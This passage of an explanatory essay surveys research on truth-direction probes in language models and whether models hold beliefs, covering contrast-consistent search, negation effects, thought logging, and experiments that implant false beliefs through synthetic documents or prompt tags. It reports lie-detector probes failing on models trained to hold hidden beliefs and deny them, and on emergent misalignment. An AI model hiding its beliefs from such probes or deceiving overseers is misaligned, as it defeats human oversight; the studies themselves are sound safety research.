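A classifier with no information about negated sentences would get about half of them right. The tested classifiers did worse, so they must have responded to something whose relation to truth often reverses when a sentence contains "not". Extra training that included the original, un-negated versions of the test sentences and 550 negated sentences about companies raised accuracy only slightly above chance. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the classifiers to an image program that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and so calls a cow on a beach a camel.

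### Searching for truth without labels

Another drawback of training with labels is that people must already know the answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

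CCS starts from pairs of texts that give opposite answers to the same question. For each text, a probe turns the model's activation into a probability that the text is true. If *x*⁺ is the affirmative text and *x*⁻ the negative one, training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$L=\big[\,p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\,\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises it unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. Here are four possible outputs for "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals":

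| *p*("Cats are mammals") | *p*("Cats are not mammals") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last row is wrong about biology but has the same loss as the correct row. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups but can't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labeling the groups and reported the higher accuracy, so it could not fall below 50%.

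The probe could also reach a low loss by detecting the word "not", or a final "Yes" or "No". To prevent this, the researchers subtracted the average activation of the affirmative texts from each affirmative text's activation, and did the same for the negative texts.

Across five models and ten datasets of questions about, for example, film reviews, short stories and common sense, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, and a classifier trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. In another test, wrongly answered questions were placed before the real one to encourage the models to continue with wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS, applied to UnifiedQA's activations, was right 83.8% of the time, slightly more than without the misleading questions.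 The activations therefore still distinguished right answers from wrong ones when the model's output had become less reliable.

CCS did much worse, at 61.7%, on GPT-J, the only one of these models that processes text purely from left to right, as today's chatbots do. Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA 30b with simple factual sentences and their negations, and it scored between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, their probe gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to detect the negation despite the subtraction. Their probe was a small nonlinear network, which can still detect differences between two groups that have the same average.

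Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other way of sorting questions into two groups. For example, a probe could output 1 for the affirmative text and 0 for the negative one if the question contains the letter *k*, and 0 and 1 if it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. The proof doesn't show that training would ever arrive at such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute the feature from the activations. In practice, CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent.

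The researchers demonstrated this on film reviews with Chinchilla-70B, a DeepMind language model. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the rest. CCS then did no better than chance at identifying whether a review was positive. Many of the probes instead identified the added word perfectly, though the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

A more realistic version added a sentence about what a character, Alice, thought of the film, and CCS learned to predict Alice's opinion rather than the review's. In a third experiment, on sorting texts by topic, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms. On the texts about companies, where her views made a difference, almost half the probes still learned her opinion. Two standard clustering methods that don't use logical consistency gave much the same results as CCS, so the consistency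 loss probably contributed little to the method's successes.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to the subtraction step. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts of a pair, their wording. Burns and colleagues in effect assumed that the next most prominent difference would be the model's knowledge, but it may be Alice's opinion instead.

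### The difference between two averages

Labels therefore seem hard to avoid, but better data can make them more useful. For *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used fixed templates to write short, uncontroversial statements about which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger, and what a Spanish word means. They also wrote negated versions of some statements. They ran the statements through LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

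To decide which activations to study, they gave the model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. They then replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same text about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the city's name changed the answer, as expected. So did replacing those at the end of the statement, especially at the full stop. The model seems to collect information about the whole statement there.

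Marks and Tegmark's preferred method of finding a *truth direction* is very simple. They average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

$$\boldsymbol{\theta}=\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{true}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{false}}$$

To score a new statement, subtract the overall average activation from the statement's activation and take the dot product of the result with **θ**. A statement that scores above zero counts as true. The usual alternative, logistic regression, finds the direction that best separates the training examples, which may tilt away from the feature's own direction to avoid interference from other features.

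In the two larger models, directions found using statements that compare two numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish translations as true or false. The two topics share almost no vocabulary, so the probe can't have learned a list of words associated with false statements.

Fixed word associations of the kind Barenholtz studied are also a poor explanation for a linear probe's success on statements about cities. A linear probe on averaged word vectors in effect scores each word and adds up the scores. "Paris is in France" and "Tokyo is in Japan" together contain the same words as "Paris is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in France", so such a probe can't rate both true sentences above both false ones. A probe that succeeds on these statements therefore relies on the language model to match Paris with France.

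To test whether the model uses the direction, Marks and Tegmark showed it two labelled examples followed by a new statement about a Spanish word, and compared the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" as the next word. They then added **θ** to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. A score of 0 means that this had no effect, and 1 means that the model now treated false statements just as it normally treats true ones, or the reverse. Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. If the intervention raises the figure for false statements to 0.59, it has closed 1.19 of a gap of 1.4, and the score is 0.85. The model with 13 billion parameters produced these scores:

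| Statements used to find the direction | Difference of averages, false to true | Difference of averages, true to false | Logistic regression, false to true | Logistic regression, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
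| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

A direction calculated from sentences about cities made the model label false translations as true, which is the kind of effect the test of use requires. Directions from logistic regression classified the translations about as accurately as those from the difference of averages, but they had much less influence on this model. The gap in influence was smaller in the largest model.

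The direction in the last row came from texts that each ended with either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. These texts weren't factual statements, yet the direction still had a large effect. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because true translations are also much more probable than false ones, but they list the result among the things they can't explain.

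### Why a single direction failed under negation

The Spanish and city experiments may also help explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results. In some layers, the direction from false to true for affirmative statements about cities was at right angles to the direction for negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions. A *general* direction separates true statements from false ones, whether or not they contain "not". A *polarity-sensitive* direction also separates them, but true and false statements swap sides when they are negated.

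The polarity-sensitive direction might represent only how closely a statement's terms are associated, a possibility that Marks and Tegmark had raised. "Paris" and "France" are as closely associated in the false statement "Paris is not in France" as in the true statement "Paris is in France".

Suppose the polarity-sensitive component is twice as strong as the general one (the numbers here are invented). The difference of averages for the two affirmative statements below is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). For all four statements, it is (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0).

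| Statement | Position (general, polarity-sensitive) | Score along (2, 4) | Score along (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The direction computed from the affirmative statements separates those statements perfectly but misclassifies both negated ones. This is how a classifier can do worse than chance on negations even though the model's activations separate true negated statements from false ones quite well. If the two components were equally strong, both negated statements would score 0 and the probe could not tell them apart. When the direction is computed from all four statements, the polarity-sensitive parts cancel out, which is probably why adding negated sentences improved Marks and Tegmark's city direction.

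Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in LLaMA-3-8B, LLaMA-2-13B and Gemma-7B. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, a classifier that estimates both directions was about 94% accurate on simple statements and about 95% accurate on longer scenarios in which the model itself lied. On those longer scenarios, logistic regression was 79% accurate and CCS was 73% accurate.

The two-dimensional picture describes only part of what happens inside the network. Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer of each model, while Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined every layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities ranked almost every false negated statement above every true one. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to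 truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues used, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-sensitive one, and probes trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones. The model therefore seems to start with something like association and compute the effect of "not" over several layers.

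### Topics, formats and harder statements

Larger models have more consistent truth directions. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false "larger than" statements separated along one direction, and "smaller than" statements along the opposite one. In the 70B model, both kinds separated along a common direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently under negation, and it questions whether every language model has a truth direction. Its probes transferred well from simple statements to logical combinations of them, but Poulis and colleagues note that the probes transferred less well to general-knowledge exams and trivia questions.

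Those datasets differ from simple statements in many ways, so Poulis and colleagues varied only the number of steps needed to check a statement. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one; guessing gives 0.5. Probes worked almost perfectly on single facts and on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a model can check without really counting. With five cities in the list, a probe trained on the two-city version scored only 0.57. A probe trained on the five-city version scored 0.82, so the activations contained information about truth that the two-city probe did not pick up. For arithmetic with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, a direction separating true from false equations appeared in later layers than the one for facts. With two or three operations, true and false equations became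 hard to separate.

Some of these failures may have occurred because the models couldn't answer the questions. There is no reason to expect a truth direction for an equation that the model can't work out, and the researchers didn't check whether their models could answer the harder questions. All four models also had fewer than 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Asking the model to judge a statement also changes the truth direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement about cities produced a direction almost at right angles to the one found when the model simply read the sentence. Different wordings of the request produced very similar directions. Probes trained on arithmetic also transferred better to facts when the prompt included such a request. Reading a sentence and evaluating it may be different operations for a model, and a probe trained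 on one may provide little information about the other.

*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. The activation at the end of a long conversation reflects everything said so far, so a single score along the truth direction can't show which claim is being scored.

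There is less evidence about whether these directions work across languages. Azaria and Mitchell tested only English sentences. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether the general direction might be a combination of narrower features that would fail on, say, French text. Bürger replied that nobody can rule this out without testing every possible kind of input, though the direction had still worked when the topic, sentence type or final punctuation mark changed.

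Junteng Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that probes trained on one task failed on others, but that training on more than 40 datasets made them generalise better. This helps in building a working detector, but it is weaker evidence that a model represents truth with a single feature, because a probe trained on that many datasets could combine several features that each work on some of them.

### Five readings of a truth direction

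A direction that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan" could mark any of the following:

- statements that are true
- statements that people widely assert or believe
- text that is likely to occur
- statements that the current speaker endorses
- statements that the model itself takes to be true

The evidence counts most clearly against the explanation that the probes detect likely text rather than truth. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates", presumably because people often write the first sentence, even if they don't believe it. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier gave the first sentence a score of 0.03 and the second 0.62. Negation provides a more systematic test. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, so likely negated statements tend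 to be false. On data of this kind, Marks and Tegmark's probes for likely text did worse than chance, while probes trained on true and false statements avoided this problem when their training data included negations. Likelihood still seems to be related to whatever the truth direction represents, because the likely-text direction strongly affected the model's answers.

Widely believed statements are much harder to separate from true ones, because researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes, and most people believe those. Azaria and Mitchell's data label as true the claim that humans have five senses, but Levinstein and Herrmann point out that it is not clearly true. A probe that tracked popular belief might match such a label better than one that tracked truth. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would logical consistency, because the probabilities of "true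 and commonly believed" and its negation also add up to 1. Comparisons of numbers help somewhat. Hardly anyone has written that sixty-one is larger than seventy-four, or denied it, so a direction that transfers from such comparisons to statements about Spanish vocabulary doesn't just track how often people assert something. But most people would agree with the true comparisons if asked, and Marks and Tegmark accept that they can't rule out that the direction represents "commonly believed" rather than "true".

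Researchers can test whether a direction tracks the truth or the speaker's opinion by using a speaker who is wrong. The experiment with Alice's opinions tested unsupervised methods this way, and they tracked her opinion instead of the review. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers from three language models that were playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed to identify the false answers. They did especially badly when the researchers compared true and false answers from the same character, which prevents a probe from succeeding just by recognising that a conspiracy theorist is speaking.

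Context affects how probes classify a statement even when the prompt has no character. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2025), a supporting or contradicting premise came before the statement, and the probes' classification of the statement generally depended on that premise. The researchers also moved a premise's activation along the truth direction to test whether this would change the position of a statement that the premise entailed or contradicted. The dependence on premises fits "true according to this text" better than "true in the real world", since a direction that marked only real-world truth should classify a statement about geography the same way whatever the premise. The mechanism proposed by Ravfogel and colleagues also suggests this reading, because in it the distinction is useful for predicting whether the *next* statement will be true. But irrelevant premises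 often changed the classification too, which doesn't fit any of the five readings.

What is true and what a model takes to be true can differ only where the model is mistaken. A model has no access to facts beyond what it has learned or can work out, so if a probe correctly labels a statement about which the model has the wrong information, the probe was right by chance or has itself learned the fact. The standard datasets deliberately avoid such cases by using statements that the models very probably know. UnifiedQA's behaviour after the misleading questions shows that a probe can be right when a model's output is wrong, but on that evidence alone the activations might reflect the correct answer without the model accepting it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested probes on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and the models' written reasoning confirmed that they held them. Probes that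 had detected ordinary prompted lies did much worse when these models said the opposite of what they believed.

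## What turns an encoded content into a belief

A language model that continues a detective novel has to keep track of what has happened in the story. If the butler burned the letter in chapter two, no character should find it intact in chapter five. This content passes the test of use, but the model need not believe that the butler or the letter existed. A model that believed every novel it had read would treat fictional events as real when answering questions about history.

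To write a novel well, the model also has to represent what several people believe. The detective may believe that the gardener did it, the butler may pretend to agree, and the user who asked for the story may think that all butlers are dishonest. "The detective believes that the gardener did it" can be true in the story while "The gardener did it" is false in it, and neither is true of the real world. A probe that responds to a character's acceptance of a claim can easily be mistaken for a probe of the model's own beliefs, as when unsupervised probes picked up Alice's opinion of a film.

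### Beliefs in activations and in weights

A person can know for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. Philosophers call this kind of lasting belief *dispositional*, as opposed to an *occurrent* judgement, which the person is actively making. Chalmers suggests that in a network, dispositional beliefs would be in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations.

Almost all the evidence from probes concerns activations. When a truth probe gives "Paris is in France" a high score, the score measures how the model reacts to that sentence at that moment. This is evidence of a standing belief only if the model would react similarly on other occasions and to other wordings. Chalmers suggests that a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer has a false belief. If a model's answer changes with the wording of the question, it makes different judgements at different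 times and has no stable belief. He compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people.

A model can also pick up information from its prompt without any change to its weights. If a user mentions that her office has moved to Leeds, the model can rely on this for the rest of the conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, allow that this may be a short-term change of belief, but leave open how stable a model's beliefs must be over time.

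### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

To tell whether a language model has beliefs, Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to determine what it writes. They point out that bets, which can reveal what a person believes, don't work with a language model, because it can't receive the winnings and might not care about them. But researchers can read and change all of its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, which a tag can meet to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The truth directions that researchers have found in language models are the obvious candidates for such a tag.

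*Accuracy* means that the tag is correct for things the model very probably knows. This is a condition because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well. Similarly, people interpreting a speaker of an unknown language start by assuming that she is right about whether it is raining, but not about quantum computing. Truth directions do well on this condition, at least for simple statements. However, researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, which excludes the claim that humans have free will, even though they may want to know what a model thinks about it. A tag for "true in this novel" would also pass the test unless it included statements whose truth differs between the novel and the real world.

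*Coherence* covers much of what the tests of invariance and truth relations require. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same score, and a statement and its negation should get opposite ones. If the tag works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author", it should also work for the two joined by "and", in either order. Truth directions only partly meet this condition, since those computed from affirmative statements often failed on negated ones. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't accept that it is both even and odd. Coherence is too weak a condition on its own, though, because what is true in a well-plotted novel is also coherent.

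*Uniformity* means that the same tag works for every subject. If true statements about cities lay on one side of a direction and true statements about plants on the other, a researcher could not use that direction to find out what the model believes about medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein include this condition for practical reasons. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but people could hardly find them. The evidence is mixed. A direction computed from comparisons of numbers worked on Spanish translations, but other directions transferred poorly to lists of five cities and to long conversations.

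*Use* means that the tag affects the model's output the way a belief should. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a prompt about someone who is leaving the house in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. If researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model now recommends the newspaper, the tag seems to work as a belief. In a simpler experiment, Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction to their model's activations, which made it label false translations as true. This shows that the model's verdicts depend on the direction, but it doesn't show that its advice would. A general test is hard to design because the right prediction depends on the model's goal. For example, true beliefs would help both a truthful model and a deceptive one, but the two would write different things.

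### Thought logging

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined that we knew everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, and asked how we could work out what he believes, desires and means. Nobody knows that much about a person's brain, but engineers come close to knowing it about a neural network. Chalmers therefore proposes *thought logging*, in which a logger would take a full description of an AI system, perhaps with some facts about its surroundings, and list the system's propositional attitudes over time. The log of a chess program might show the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, a new goal of making that move, and finally the move. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. The logger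 could instead record only active judgements, or only the most important attitudes.

It would also need a theory of what gives a state its content. The two usual answers are the information the state carries and the way the system uses it. Chalmers thinks information works well for perception, where certain neurons represent edges because their firing correlates with edges. He thinks use works better for abstract contents such as addition or democracy, but it often leaves several contents possible. He judges the existing tools partly by whether they supply evidence about information or about use.

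Causal tracing tests whether a model uses an encoded content. Researchers corrupt the model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer places the tower in Paris, then restore the original activations one layer at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. By editing the layer they identify, they can make the model place the tower in Rome and advise tourists to fly there. But the edited model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", and the method handles only one fact at a time.

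Probes rely mainly on the information that a model's vectors carry. They need examples that researchers already know to be true or false, and it is unclear how to extend them from beliefs to goals. Propositional probes, which produce outputs such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse), remove the need for a separate probe for each proposition, but only within a narrow range of subjects.

A sparse autoencoder is better suited to a log because it doesn't require a list of contents in advance. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a much longer vector in which almost every number is zero. Anthropic trained one on Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million units, of which only around 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to have a meaning that people could identify. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model talk about the bridge obsessively. But most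 units seem to stand for concepts rather than whole propositions, and some may not stand for anything the model is thinking about. For example, a unit for sycophancy is active when the model flatters someone, but people can flatter without thinking about flattery.

A language model's written reasoning already consists of sentences, some of which state goals and probabilities. Chalmers objects that this reasoning often gives false reasons for the model's answer and probably leaves out much of what led to it. Newer tools, such as natural language autoencoders, instead produce sentences from the model's activations.

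### Many propositions in the same weights

We can log a network's standing beliefs only if it has some. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory works like certain neural networks, then even people have no standing beliefs.

In everyday explanations, beliefs are separate from one another. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. It makes sense to ask whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both.

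The researchers trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". It learned them all, and it also accepted "Cats have legs", which was not in its training data. They then trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, but no identifiable part of the second network stored the extra statement. Each judgement involved many weights, and each weight contributed to many judgements. Ramsey and colleagues drew the following argument from this:

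1. According to common sense, a belief is a separate state with a content, which a person can gain or lose on its own and which plays a part in some inferences but not others.
2. Networks like these have no such state for each proposition they store.
3. If human memory works like these networks, then nothing in a human mind is much like a belief as common sense conceives it.
4. If nothing in the correct theory is much like what an older theory described, then what the older theory described does not exist.
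5. So if human memory works like these networks, people have no beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues did not claim that human memory works this way. The principle about older theories is meant to distinguish scientific changes that correct our beliefs about a thing from those that show the thing does not exist. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was wrong about the planets, but not that there are no planets. When physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules, they showed that caloric, the fluid in the older theory, does not exist. Ramsey and colleagues admit that it takes judgement to decide which kind of change a new theory brings.

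Some philosophers reject the premise about common sense because they think common sense includes no view about how the brain stores beliefs. Chalmers similarly holds that a system can have propositional attitudes even if its design isn't built around them. Other critics looked for separate states in the network and suggested that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in the four hidden units when the network processes "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues answered that this pattern lasts only as long as the processing, whereas people keep their beliefs while asleep. A disposition to produce the pattern does last, but the same weights underlie all such dispositions, so there is no clear sense in which one of Clouseau's beliefs could be active while the other was not. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that the discovery of a hidden system of separate codes in networks like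 theirs would seriously undermine the argument.

Truth directions are not a discovery of this kind. All the statements a model accepts would lie on the same side of such a direction, so it doesn't separate one belief from another. Feng and Steinhardt's experiment with Alice and Bob is more relevant, because it found separable states in the activations that had contents and affected the output. If Clouseau's clues were in a prompt, researchers could alter the activations for the hotel, leave those for the train unchanged, and see whether the model still concluded that the butler was lying. For occurrent beliefs, this is a good answer to the argument.

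For dispositional beliefs, the separate states would have to be in the weights. The Eiffel Tower edit changes one fact and some of its consequences, which suggests that the weights store facts separately to some extent. But someone who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would also name it when asked about towers in Rome. The answer to Ramsey and colleagues is therefore much weaker for dispositional beliefs, which are the ones they mainly had in mind.

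### Whether there are facts for a log to record

*Interpretivists* such as Donald Davidson hold that a person has whatever beliefs we would attribute to her under the interpretation that makes most sense of what she does. Several interpretations may be equally good. A woman who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or she may expect sun and want shade. Watching her for longer would probably settle this case, but Davidson and W. V. Quine argued that incompatible interpretations could remain even given all the evidence. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies the point to thought logging. If several sets of beliefs and desires fit an AI system equally well, there may be no unique list to recover, and the log's contents will depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand.

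Defenders can reply that researchers can examine a model's internal states as well as its behaviour. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was responding to his handler's unintended cues. When a child or a crow does something clever, we have good reason to think it intelligent, because we know its brain resembles an adult human's in relevant ways. We have no such knowledge about language models, so Grzankowski recommends looking at their internal states. Internal evidence could also distinguish the two reasons for taking an umbrella, if one of them involved a state that carried information about rain.

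Internal evidence may still not settle every case. The experiments on truth directions used activations, and their results fit the interpretation that these directions represent what is "commonly believed" almost as well as the interpretation that they represent what is "true". Better experiments might distinguish the two. Even if several interpretations fit the results of every possible experiment equally well, a log could record the entries on which they all agreed.

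Other critics doubt that beliefs about propositions are the right units for describing a network. Patricia and Paul Churchland regard belief and desire as crude categories of folk psychology, and AI systems may fit these categories even less well than people do. Chalmers expects researchers to refine the categories rather than abandon them. A description of the algorithm might predict a system's behaviour better, but it could be too complicated for people to understand, and it wouldn't give the system's reasons. He also proposes a broader notion of attitude that doesn't require a mind, so that even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of 70. Because this notion is so broad, saying that a language model has attitudes tells us very little about it. The important questions are which contents its attitudes can have and how they combine to produce its behaviour.

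Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a model trained only to predict words might track truth because this helps it predict text. They are replying to the further objection that such a model knows nothing about the world, which they say confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans track the truth about many things as a by-product. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the network's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers altered the activations for one square, the network's moves fit the altered board.

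Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, and that their activations can be true or false. But on nearly every theory, having beliefs also requires stable dispositions to act. The way language models play games suggests that they have such dispositions, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think the evidence is decisive.

### Teaching a model something false

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 falsehoods, usually one at a time. The most plausible concerned events after the end of the model's training data. The least plausible, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, contradicted basic knowledge. The researchers compared three methods: putting persuasive instructions at the start of the prompt, editing the weights in much the way others had changed where a model locates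 the Eiffel Tower, and *synthetic document fine-tuning*. For the last, a language model writes 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that presuppose the falsehood, and the researchers train Llama on them, mixed with ordinary web pages.

One of the falsehoods was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model would apply this claim in other tasks, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Both the instructions and the documents usually led the model to use the false claims in tasks like these, but editing the weights mostly failed to do so.

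They then challenged the claims by telling the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, and by having another model argue with it for four turns. Models that had only received instructions often gave up the claim. Models trained on documents usually kept it, and some tried to persuade the other model of it. Making a reasoning model think for longer made little difference. The most absurd claims held up less well. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. By Chalmers's standard, that model had no stable belief about gravity.

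The internal evidence is harder to interpret. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the falsehoods as true and the corresponding facts as false, whether the models had been trained on documents or only given instructions. Models given only instructions often gave up the claims under pressure, so a model does not necessarily believe a claim that such a probe classifies as true. This result fits the view that truth directions mark what is true according to the text.

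Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test on a smaller model. They taught it 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then trained probes specifically to separate true from false, each time leaving out the fact they were testing. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the end of the original training data and three of the five about earlier events. But a probe can detect a falsehood even if the model doesn't disbelieve it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect that the probes relied on this.

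*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a problem for all such experiments. To check whether training implanted a belief, researchers need essentially the same methods they would use to find out whether any model has a given belief. They therefore can't use an implanted belief as a known answer for testing those methods.

### Believing whatever the prompt says

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new round of training for each set of false facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead trained a single model to accept any fact that appears between special tags in its prompt. For each of thousands of facts, they wrote several hundred documents and placed the fact in the tags before each one. They then tested the model on facts it had not seen. They counted a response as belief only if the model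 acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning.

On simple questions, the original model, Qwen3-8B, met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000. But when a user pushed back, the model abandoned the facts more readily than models trained on a single fact.

Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the middle layers. When the tags contained a falsehood, these words surfaced strongly in the original model, but in the trained model they surfaced no more than for a true fact. This is some evidence that the trained model wasn't internally rejecting the claim. But a model that merely supposed the claim might give the same reading, just as a reader absorbed in a novel doesn't keep thinking "false". An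 extra round of training, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tags, raised its scores on several tests. The researchers warn that training a model to do well on a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust.

Models trained on a single falsehood also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the "Ondari River", while the model trained on thousands of facts kept most of this ability. Teaching a model one false belief thus affected its judgements about unrelated things. This would be expected if beliefs share weights, as they did in the networks of Ramsey and colleagues.

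### Playing a character who is wrong

A model can also say false things because it is speaking as someone else. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past. One was Charles Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether". They used truth probes to measure the model's reaction to such claims, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also challenged the model's claims and asked it questions whose answers depended on them.

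Instructions to play Darwin changed what the model said but hardly changed its truth scores. The table shows the effects of three kinds of further training:

| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

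Open Character Training starts from a written description of the character's outlook and has the model practice describing itself as that character. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of harmful material, here bad medical advice, makes a model malicious in general. The emergent misalignment row uses different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so it is only roughly comparable with the other rows.

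After training on sample answers, the model often withdrew a claim while continuing to speak as the character, like an actor playing Darwin. The other two kinds of training seem to have changed more than the model's manner of speaking. But Open Character Training raised the truth scores less than half as much as emergent misalignment did, even though it made the model defend its claims slightly more often. For the models trained on sample answers, a claim's truth score also only weakly predicted whether the model would defend it (average correlation 0.21).

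## Turning activations into words

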